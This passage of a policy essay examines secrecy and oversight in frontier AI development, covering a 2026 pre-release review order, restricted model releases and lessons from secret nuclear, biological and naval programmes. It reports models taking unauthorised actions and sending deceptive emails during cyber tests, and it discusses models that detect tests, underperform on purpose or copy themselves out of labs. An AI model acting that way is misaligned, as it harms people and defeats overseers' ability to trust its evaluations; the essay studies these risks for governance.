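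eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against reading the grades as certificates that particular models are safe. Some other ratings focus on how a product behaves. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found in 2026 that Grok had "minimal content restrictions", as Lawfare notes. That kind of test is more direct, but a reviewer cannot perform it on a model that nobody outside the lab can use.

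### Why the founder's beliefs become decisive

If a company has many powerful shareholders and customers, they can resist when its chief executive underestimates a danger, though they will not always do so. A founder who controls both the money and the board can turn the same error directly into policy. That founder could also use a powerful AI system to take power, which is a separate danger from misjudging the system's risks.

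Worry about AI can lead founders to opposite decisions, so a founder's worry doesn't guarantee that a lab funded by conviction is safe. A founder who thinks AI could destroy humanity might stop, or might decide to build it before someone less careful does. SSI's founders decided to build it quickly.

Which dangers a founder takes seriously also matters. Sutskever has said that by "safe" he means safe the way nuclear plants should be, as opposed to the "trust and safety" work of internet companies, which is mostly content moderation (GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*). A lab with that priority might work hard to prevent loss of control but neglect fraud or abusive images.

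Public statements are a poor guide to how a founder will treat safety. Musk has called AI an existential threat, but his company's current framework describes exact loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative". The index's reviewers saw similar gaps between reassuring statements and conduct at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Published tests and the power of safety staff to delay a release are better evidence, and SSI has disclosed neither.

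The best argument for conviction funding is that a founder alarmed by a project could stop it. A lab with patient backers has less to lose by waiting, whereas Anthropic, with its huge spending commitments, could not pause for a year without serious financial trouble. The leading commercial labs Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and some have made them conditional on what competitors do. No conviction-funded lab is publicly known to have stopped a project because it was dangerous, though one as secretive as SSI could have done so without outsiders knowing.

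### Can a trust or a foundation replace investor pressure?

Some labs have tried to give a veto to people who neither run the company nor profit from it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the clearest attempt. Its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic for their own benefit, and the trust can elect a majority of the company's directors. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

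When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit business. It also kept a safety committee that can halt releases. The foundation received about a quarter of the shares, which give it money for charitable work but also a reason to want the business to prosper.

The index's reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance and OpenAI a C, the two highest grades in that area. These grades do not show that the trust or the foundation has changed any decision. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause while the trust existed, so the trustees either accepted the change or could not prevent it. The reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override an internal group of safety advisers.

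OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it lost because the staff could move to Microsoft. A board at a lab with no wealthy commercial rivals might have survived the same staff revolt, but it would still have had to worry about its donors. Even when OpenAI was a non-profit without shareholders, its largest backer could put it under pressure by withholding money. By OpenAI's account, Musk did this during a dispute over control in 2017, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, had to cover salaries.

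A trust would struggle to restrain a conviction-funded lab while the founder controls the money. Trustees can appoint directors, and directors can block a release, but the founder can respond by cutting off funding. The trustees would be in a stronger position if the founder handed over several years of funding in advance and could not take it back. They could then pay the money out in stages, after outside auditors had checked the lab's safety tests. They would also need a way to choose their successors without the founder, who could otherwise replace them one by one.

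When SSI launched, it did not disclose whether it even capped investors' returns (Hetzner, 2024). It promised only that its team, investors and business model were "all aligned". Such agreement reduces friction, but it may also leave the lab with nobody whose job is to disagree.

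## What does classification hide, and what does it protect?

A private lab such as Safe Superintelligence can keep its work secret only through contracts and loyalty. An employee who told a journalist about a failed safety test would risk a lawsuit, or prison if the government had classified the test. Classification can keep dangerous capabilities from hostile states and criminals, but it can also hide a mistake that people without clearance or a need to know would have noticed.

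### How information becomes secret

In the United States, Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification according to the harm a leak could do. A leak of "confidential" information could damage national security, a leak of "secret" information could cause serious damage, and a leak of "top secret" information could cause exceptionally grave damage. People who want a clearance must undergo an investigation of their finances, criminal record and personal contacts, and sometimes take a lie-detector test. This can take months or years, according to Tschirhart and Stockton's *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

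Someone with a security clearance also needs a work-related reason to see a particular file, even one at their clearance level. The most sensitive projects are further divided into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. Two engineers with top-secret clearances could therefore work on the same model and still not be allowed to tell each other what they had found.

Officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. They generally cannot classify research that a company does with its investors' money, although they can put a secrecy order on a patent application. If the government pays for a training run, they can classify the design, the test results and the record of what went wrong. The 2009 U.S. executive order on classification forbids them to classify anything in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error,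 or to avoid embarrassment, but few people outside an agency see enough to catch a violation.

Classified information is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The Act does not apply to private companies, so nationalising a lab would bring it under the Act, but the exemption would probably cover the most important records.

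The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence from a court when disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, in a lawsuit by the widows of three civilians killed when a bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it contained evidence of poor maintenance and little about the equipment. A person injured by a classified AI system could likewise have a strong case but be unable to prove it.

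### Ideas that are born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel from the moment the information exists, even if no official has classified it. This "born secret" rule binds a physicist working at home as well as a weapons laboratory. A similar law for AI would cover conviction-funded labs as well as state-funded programmes.

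Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, want the government to restrict dangerous AI but expect the First Amendment's protection of free speech to be a serious obstacle. A court would probably treat a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint, a government action that stops speech before it happens. Judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

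The First Amendment would protect some parts of a model more than others. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal court treated his source code as speech because people use code to communicate ideas, though the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which researchers write and discuss, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. The government would therefore find it easiest to restrict weights, which most leading American companies already guard, and would have the most difficulty restricting the ideas that spread through papers and job changes.

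Even the nuclear "born secret" rule is largely untested in court. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional. An AI version would be harder to defend because a paper on a training method has many harmless uses, and any catastrophe would depend on what other people later built with it.

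Secrecy about ideas can work for a while. In 1940, physicists in America withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor, according to a history that Mark and Scher quote. Leo Szilard had urged his fellow physicists to keep such results secret before the government required it. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The secrecy was useful because it left the Germans' mistake uncorrected. In a classified AI programme, limits on sharing information between teams could similarly leave the programme's own mistakes uncorrected.

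### Who can find a mistake?

To repeat a safety test, a researcher needs the model, the questions and a description of the method. Anyone with a subscription can use a commercial model, and some testers publish the rest. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, has published information about models' capabilities, according to Gizmodo. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Without those assessments, outsiders cannot point out flaws in CAISI's methods or questions.

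Publishing a failure also helps other testers avoid it. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, including sending deceptive emails. It acknowledged that it had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed that a misconfigured test had let its models reach real systems. A week later, a testing contractor described the same type of fault in a test of a Meta model (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Any lab that read Anthropic's account could check its own tests for the problem. If Anthropic's test had been a classified project, only people cleared for that project could have done so.

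Classified review can be more thorough in some ways, because cleared staff could examine weights, training data and internal logs that companies rarely show outsiders. The National Security Agency also employs some of the world's best experts on software weaknesses. But cleared reviewers are few, many share an employer, and officials can withdraw the clearance of one who objects.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

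The United States brought some of this secrecy into frontier AI in 2026, while investors were still paying for the models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber agency, CISA, to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models qualify.

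The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. Under the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the public could wait longer than 30 days, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

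The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with nobody outside able to catch errors. Some errors would still come to light, but those that understate a model's danger are the least likely to. If the NSA overstates the danger, the developer has good reason to complain, because the designation may delay its launch. If the NSA understates it, perhaps because its testers did not give the model good enough tools, the developer has little reason to object, and few other people will see the score.

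The classified test also measures only cyber capabilities. These are relevant to loss of control because a model that can hack may be able to escape its restrictions. But a model that deceived its operators or helped someone design a pathogen could fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking.

### Two restricted releases

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and told the company to suspend access by any foreign national. Another company had apparently warned officials of a way around the models' limits on finding software flaws. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, by De Mooy's count, and customers had no warning.

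The restriction may have made people safer. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is highly critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But Anthropic was still in a dispute with the Pentagon. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute and the restriction were connected, but without published evidence, outsiders could not tell whether officials had acted on a real danger or a grudge.

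OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day. OpenAI did not publicly claim that it was legally required to wait, but it had just seen the government shut down a rival's product, so the delay seems less than fully voluntary. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement de facto licensing without a law from Congress.

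### The framework that nobody published

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and decided not to release it. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to people briefed on the discussions and quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but doesn't define either term. It excludes open models. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them.

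Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's own staff would have limited access to the model. Labs often use powerful models internally before releasing them, a danger that most proposals miss. If Nolan is right, the rule could reduce that danger. But officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, and by then staff might have been using them for weeks.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework had. The administration has revealed almost nothing on these points, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's own account. On 30 October the government told the group that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.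 Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes them:

- **The framework itself.** It is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government claimed exemptions for classified information, for information that another law protects, and for internal deliberations.
- **A draft of the executive order.** The government cited this as its record on legal authority, and withheld it as privileged.
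- **Twenty-eight messages to AI labs.** Most are emails that name the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government argued that these names came from companies' confidential customer lists and that releasing them would harm national security.

The claim that the framework is classified fits poorly with what officials said in August. The executive order makes the test classified but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes a White House official explaining that things being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which implies the framework was unclassified when the White House decided not to publish it. The claim could still be valid, because an agency can classify a document after someone requests it if a senior official is personally involved. A judge can read the withheld pages in private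 to decide, though judges usually defer to the government on national security. By 6 November no court had ruled on the claims, and the framework remained unpublished.

### What good secrecy protects

Some information in this scheme should stay secret. If the questions in the cyber test leaked, a developer could train its model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill, and the model would escape review. But not all of the test needs to be secret. Makers of public benchmarks often publish their methods, results and some sample questions, and keep the remaining questions private.

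Tests can also uncover flaws in software that hospitals and banks still use. Publishing such a flaw before anyone has fixed it would help attackers, so security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a fix or a deadline of around 90 days. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate these repairs. Classification is riskier because it can last for decades and because intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws for their own use. In 2017, attackers used a stolen NSA hacking tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

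Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights. Whoever steals them can remove the safeguards and run the model without the developer's monitoring. The files are large but easy to copy. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, describe five levels of security for weights. The lowest stops amateur hackers, and the highest is meant to stop the best state espionage groups, which can employ more than a thousand people. These groups may recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, or study a building's power use for clues about the model inside.

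To resist them, a lab would need guarded buildings, servers with no outside connection, checks on where its hardware came from, and constant monitoring of staff. The NSA tightened its rules after Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, and some sensitive tasks there now need two people's approval. Similar controls would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the lab, so they help against loss of control as well as theft.

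A state-funded programme could keep its model offline, whereas a company that sells access has to risk someone extracting the model's secrets. Sella Nevo, lead author on the RAND work, told Tschirhart and Stockton in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its secrets. Researchers had already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. However, a government that kept its model offline would lose the outside users who report faults.

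A lab can protect its weights strongly without keeping everything else secret. Nevo says that most work in a lab needs no direct access to the full weights, so only small groups would have to follow the strictest rules. This would also exclude fewer talented researchers. By some estimates, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and many might never pass a background check. A programme that required top-secret clearances for everyone would exclude many people who could find faults in its models, including some who don't need access to the weights.

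### Secrets that mainly hide decisions

The case for keeping officials' decision rules secret is much weaker. A published threshold would let companies work out in advance whether the government will want to review a model. De Mooy points out that the government has long published the key lengths that trigger export controls on encryption while keeping its assessment methods classified. However, developers can design models to stay just below a known threshold. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keeping the exact questions and scores secret.

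Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. About 100 organisations had early access by August, and a list of them would show foreign spies where to look for powerful models. But a spy would gain little from knowing how officials choose the partners. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the government's standards institute publish the criteria. Unless the criteria are published, outsiders cannot tell whether a hospital network lost its place because its security was poor or because a rival had better connections in Washington.

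Secrecy has also divided the industry. The largest companies have seen the framework, and three of them commented on a draft. Many smaller labs, outside researchers and allied governments can only guess at its contents. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a left-right coalition has asked the White House to publish it. Smaller labs worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have official approval. The effect on allies may matter more for safety. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute that disclosed its own test failures could lose early access to the models it needs to examine.

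Officials could publish the legal basis for a restriction, the maximum length of a review and its outcome without helping an attacker much. De Mooy proposes yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, with prompt public notice whenever it restricts a model. A programme that builds its own models could likewise publish how many serious safety tests a model failed and how often officials went ahead anyway. A foreign spy might learn from those numbers that the programme was having trouble, but not how to copy its models or break into its systems.

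## What happened to safety in earlier secret state programmes?

Governments have run dangerous projects in secret since the 1940s, and their safety records vary widely. American nuclear officials and Soviet weapons scientists hid serious accidents from the people harmed. The US Navy, which also keeps its reactor designs secret, has run reactors at sea for seventy years without a reactor accident. These cases show who knew about each danger, who could have stopped the work, and how long it took outsiders to learn the truth. They cannot show how often secret programmes fail, because historians know only the secrets that eventually came out.

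### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation is that the designers assumed one form of lithium in the fuel was almost inert, but the bomb's fast neutrons could turn it into more fuel. The full reasons for the miscalculation remain classified.

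Insiders were less surprised than that gap suggests. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history written from inside the nuclear weapons establishment, reports that eleven days before the test, the designers told its scientific leaders that the yield could reach 15 megatons. It argues that the fallout would have reached inhabited islands even at the expected yield, because the planners had misunderstood how fallout behaves. After a 10-megaton test in 1952, scientists could find only about 5% of the radioactive debris. Many concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would disperse and decay before it came down. The planners added some safety margins for Bravo, but they assumed that the dangerous debris would fall from a column 15 miles wide. The cloud was about 100 miles across, and heavy particles fell out of it within hours.

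Tight budgets made things worse. The planners decided to avoid evacuating islanders if they could, and the Pacific Command declined to set aside transport for an emergency. On the afternoon of the test, a radiation meter on Rongerik atoll went off its scale. Requests for survey flights then sat in a ship's radio room for about twelve hours. The Navy did not begin evacuating the people of Rongelap, 110 miles from the explosion, until the morning of 3 March. By then they had received an estimated 130 roentgens of radiation, more than thirty times the limit the test's commanders had set for their own staff.

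The secret lasted thirteen days, until a Japanese fishing boat returned to port on 14 March with 23 contaminated crewmen, one of whom died that September. The boat had been outside the official danger area, which the United States had drawn to keep spies away rather than to mark where fallout might land. For security reasons, American specialists refused to tell the crew's doctors what was in the radioactive ash.

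On 31 March Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, blamed the fallout on an unexpected change in the wind. Scientists on the test had already traced it to the huge cloud, and their commanders told the AEC in April that the winds had been close to the forecast. The wind story still survived for decades, and Kunkle and Ristvet were correcting it as late as 2013.

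### Hanford

At the Hanford plutonium factory in Washington State, the biggest releases came from routine production. Hanford put nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air between 1944 and 1947, according to ACHRE, a 1990s presidential committee on Cold War radiation experiments. Hanford's health staff knew that iodine was a hazard, but farmers downwind did not. In 1946 security agents took a Hanford biologist, disguised as an agriculture official, around local farms to measure iodine in the animals' thyroids. During the war General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had refused a practice evacuation because it would have drawn attention to the site.

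Hanford then cut its emissions without any public pressure. The AEC took over in 1947, and its advisers concluded that wartime risks were no longer justified. Staff let the used fuel cool longer before processing, so more of the iodine decayed, and installed scrubbers to catch much of the rest. By 1949 daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. A secret programme can therefore correct itself if it has competent safety staff and its leaders are no longer in a desperate hurry.

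But the same leaders could switch the safeguards off. In December 1949 the Air Force wanted a radioactive plume to practise on because it hoped to find Soviet plutonium factories by their emissions. For this "Green Run", Hanford processed fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the scrubbers off. It released about 8,000 curies of iodine. The scientist in charge went ahead even though the weather was wrong for the test, and the plume hung over the area for several days. Radioactivity on some vegetation reached 400 times the level thought safe for livestock. Hanford's manager called the risk to personnel negligible but wrote that his safety staff would resist doing it again. Nobody there yet knew that milk would be the main way people, especially children, took in the iodine.

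ACHRE judged that the Green Run did little harm to public health, though this was partly luck. The government kept the test secret until 1986. The committee accepted that the government had good reason to hide the test's purpose, but noted that officials can sometimes warn people about a risk without explaining the reason for it. The AEC also kept some secrets for reasons unrelated to the Soviet Union. According to Goodman, who studied the releases for the committee, the AEC's insurance branch gained a formal role in deciding which documents to declassify, to protect the agency and its officials from lawsuits.

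### Two Soviet secrets

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design with a dangerous flaw in its control rods. Operators pushed the rods into the core to slow the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators reinserted a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite displaced water from the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so an emergency shutdown could speed the reaction up for a few seconds.

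Engineers found this effect in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised design changes, but made none, according to a 1992 review by safety advisers to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. A letter translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl reports that engineers had already measured a slightly weaker version of the effect at two of Chernobyl's reactors, including the one that later exploded. Chernobyl's operators had never learned what caused a 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad.

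Soviet experts mainly blamed the operators when they presented the disaster to the IAEA in August 1986. They admitted that steam bubbles in the core could cause a surge of power, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported, but they did not mention the rods. They acknowledged the rod flaw only in 1987, after Western analysts had worked out that something like it must have played a part. The 1992 review called it "reprehensible" that the defect had gone uncorrected for so long. But secrecy doesn't fully explain the failure, since the designers and the plants had received the warning. The Soviet Union also lacked an independent regulator that could make the designer fix the rods.

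In the other Soviet case, the military hid an accident even from local leaders. In April 1979, workers at Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours without it, blowing anthrax spores over part of the city. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, but the true toll is uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that a few people on the base knew at the time what had happened. Officials told everyone else that the victims had eaten tainted meat.

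An émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident that October. American intelligence agencies soon suspected the laboratory, and the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence. Meselson doubted the agencies' account. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their autopsy data in the United States, and he called the meat story plausible. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how he changed his mind only after he reached the city in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Meselson was an honest and expert outsider, but without access to the site he had helped to make a false story credible.

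Boris Yeltsin, the regional Communist Party chief in 1979, believed that the military and the KGB had lied to him too. As Russia's president, he admitted the truth in 1992. By then the Soviet military had moved anthrax production to a remote town in Kazakhstan and developed a strain three times as lethal.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the heat from this reaction might spread it through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says that Teller took the worry to colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who led the Manhattan Project's theoretical work. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, another senior physicist, wanted all work on the bomb to stop if there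 was even a slight chance of this happening.

The physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of very hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Three of them wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They concluded that, whatever the temperature, "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). At the worst temperatures they considered, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, though a further cooling effect widened the margin. They still recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

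This was a success for a secret programme. A scientist could raise an alarming possibility, and some of the best-qualified people in the world checked it before the test. But because the answer was reassuring, nobody found out whether the project's leaders would have accepted a worrying one. Good physicists can also leave something out of a calculation, as some of their successors did before Castle Bravo.

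### Why the Navy's reactors stayed safe

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme from its beginnings in the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so an admiral who wanted a ship sooner could not simply overrule him. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who would run the reactors, and his representatives in the shipyards reported directly to him. Crews trained on working reactors on land and had to report even minor faults. He also sailed on the first sea trials of almost every nuclear submarine, so he would have been on board if one had failed.

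The Navy has since run its reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Soviet navy, which was at least as secretive, had fatal reactor accidents in 1961, 1968 and 1985. This suggests that how a programme is organised can matter more than whether it is secret, although the two fleets also differed in funding and industrial quality.

Rickover's authority did not cover the whole submarine. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive with 129 people on board. In the most widely accepted explanation, a pipe joint burst, the spray shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice then blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface. Before the voyage, the shipyard had tested 145 of roughly 3,000 similar joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress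 in 2003 that 14% of the tested joints were substandard. If those joints were typical, *Thresher* went to sea with about 400 substandard joints.

Within months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a set of rules covering only the parts that keep water out and bring a submarine back to the surface. Each of those parts must have a measurement or test record that others can check. The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement. Only a separate group of engineers can, and a third group audits both.

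The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the loss of *Thresher* led it to create the SUBSAFE safety programme. It has lost one since, *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not completed its SUBSAFE work because the Navy needed it at sea. Later submarines were also better built, so the improvement was not all due to SUBSAFE. The Navy announced the loss of *Thresher* within hours but did not begin releasing most of the evidence until 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued.

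### What separated the safe programmes

| Case | Who knew of the hazard beforehand | Who could halt the work | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | Scientists knew that the yield and fallout were uncertain | The test's military commander and scientific director | After 13 days; the wind story lasted decades |
| Hanford | Health staff and managers | Site managers and the AEC | 1986, for the Green Run |
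| RBMK control rods | The designers and the plants they warned | The designers and ministries | 1987, four years after the tests at Ignalina |
| Sverdlovsk | Staff at the laboratory | The military | Rumours within six months; admission after 13 years |
| Atmospheric ignition | A small group of physicists | The Manhattan Project's leaders | The 1950s, from participants |
| Naval reactors | Engineers, crews and some members of Congress | Rickover | The general risk was public; designs remain secret |
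| *Thresher* | Shipyard inspectors and managers | Navy commanders | The loss within hours; most evidence from 2020 |

How quickly outsiders learned the truth was unrelated to how well a programme handled safety. Castle Bravo became public within two weeks, while the ignition calculation stayed secret for more than a decade. Publicity can prevent a second accident, and it gives victims a chance of compensation, but in most of these cases it came too late to prevent the first accident.

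The programmes differed more in their internal arrangements. Rickover and the SUBSAFE engineers could refuse a design without having to answer for the delay. At Castle Bravo, the leaders who judged the fallout risk also had to deliver the test. They had the power to stop it, and they later cancelled two other tests they thought unnecessary or bound to fail. But nobody outside their chain of command could insist on evacuating the islands before the test.

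The Navy also learned from small failures. Soviet plants had two warnings about the RBMK, in 1975 and 1983, and did almost nothing in response. The missing debris from the 1952 bomb test was also a warning, but most of the planners took it as good news.

Personal responsibility also mattered. Rickover stayed in his post for more than three decades, so he could not leave a bad design to his successor. An executive order in 1982 gave later directors eight-year terms for much the same reason. But this arrangement depends heavily on one person's integrity, and the Navy censured Rickover in 1985 for accepting gifts from a shipbuilder.

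The safe programmes also had more reason to be careful, because an accident could have killed their own people. Rickover's ships carried Navy crews, and igniting the atmosphere would have killed the physicists along with everyone else. By contrast, the fallout from Castle Bravo landed mostly on islanders who had no say in the test, and Hanford's radioactive iodine fell on farms. If that pattern holds for AI, a government might guard more carefully against loss of control, which threatens its own officials, than against harm to outsiders.

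Seven cases cannot show which of these features matters most, especially as the Navy had all of them at once.

### Manhattan or Apollo?

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes the Apollo programme as a better model. It estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. That is about a seventh of what the four biggest technology firms plan to spend in 2026.

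The Manhattan Project was military, secret and devoted to a single weapon. Chessen and Martell argue that an AI project built that way would concentrate power and make the public suspicious of AI. Apollo was civilian and mostly public, and it spread skills and technology through the economy. The Apollo-style AI project they propose would also pay for safety research and rigorous testing.

Their case rests more on trust and economic benefits than on accident records, and Apollo's record was mixed. In January 1967 three astronauts died when fire broke out in their capsule during a ground test. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, a known fire hazard, and the hatch opened inwards. Members of Congress learned only afterwards that a NASA review had severely criticised the company that built the capsule. But investigators published their findings in about ten weeks, whereas Soviet officials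 took far longer to admit what had happened at Sverdlovsk. NASA also flew no astronauts for twenty months while it redesigned the spacecraft.

Despite its openness, NASA later lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts after managers had discounted engineers' concerns. The board that investigated the second loss, in 2003, cited the Navy's reactor programme and SUBSAFE as examples for NASA to learn from. An AI programme could protect its model weights as closely as the Navy protects its reactor designs, and report its accidents as publicly as NASA did after the fire.

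### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A reactor can surprise its operators, but it has no goals and cannot work out what they want to see. SUBSAFE relies on test records, and a pipe joint performs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, so an AI programme could copy the Navy's independent engineers and audits and still collect misleading evidence.

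AI researchers also lack a theory like the one that made the ignition calculation possible. Physicists could set a limit on how much energy the air would gain and lose, but nobody can yet calculate a similar limit on what a new model will be able to do or how it will behave. The Navy's engineers knew how strong a joint had to be, whereas AI developers still disagree about what evidence would show that a model is safe. Models also change much faster than submarines, so a lab would have to repeat its safety checks every few months.

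AI has some safety advantages over these earlier technologies. Developers can run a model through millions of tests for less than the price of one submarine, and they can send a correction to every copy they control. But escape and theft are much worse with software. The Sverdlovsk outbreak did not spread beyond the area downwind of the leak, because anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. A stolen or escaped model could run on thousands of computers at once, and every copy would have the same flaws. After *Thresher* sank, the Navy kept its other submarines to shallower depths until engineers had certified them, but no government could impose a similar limit on copies of a model it no longer controlled.

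## How do military aims change what a model is built to do?

A developer may be unable to correct the copies of its model that run on a military's classified networks, and the military may want those copies to behave differently from the ones sold to the public.

### What a military asks for

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wants models that civilian customers rarely need. Projects in its January 2026 AI strategy, signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth, include AI agents that help run battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. Hegseth wanted the latest models on military systems at every level of classification within 30 days of their public release. He also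 ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to all AI contracts within 180 days, so that no supplier could forbid a lawful use.

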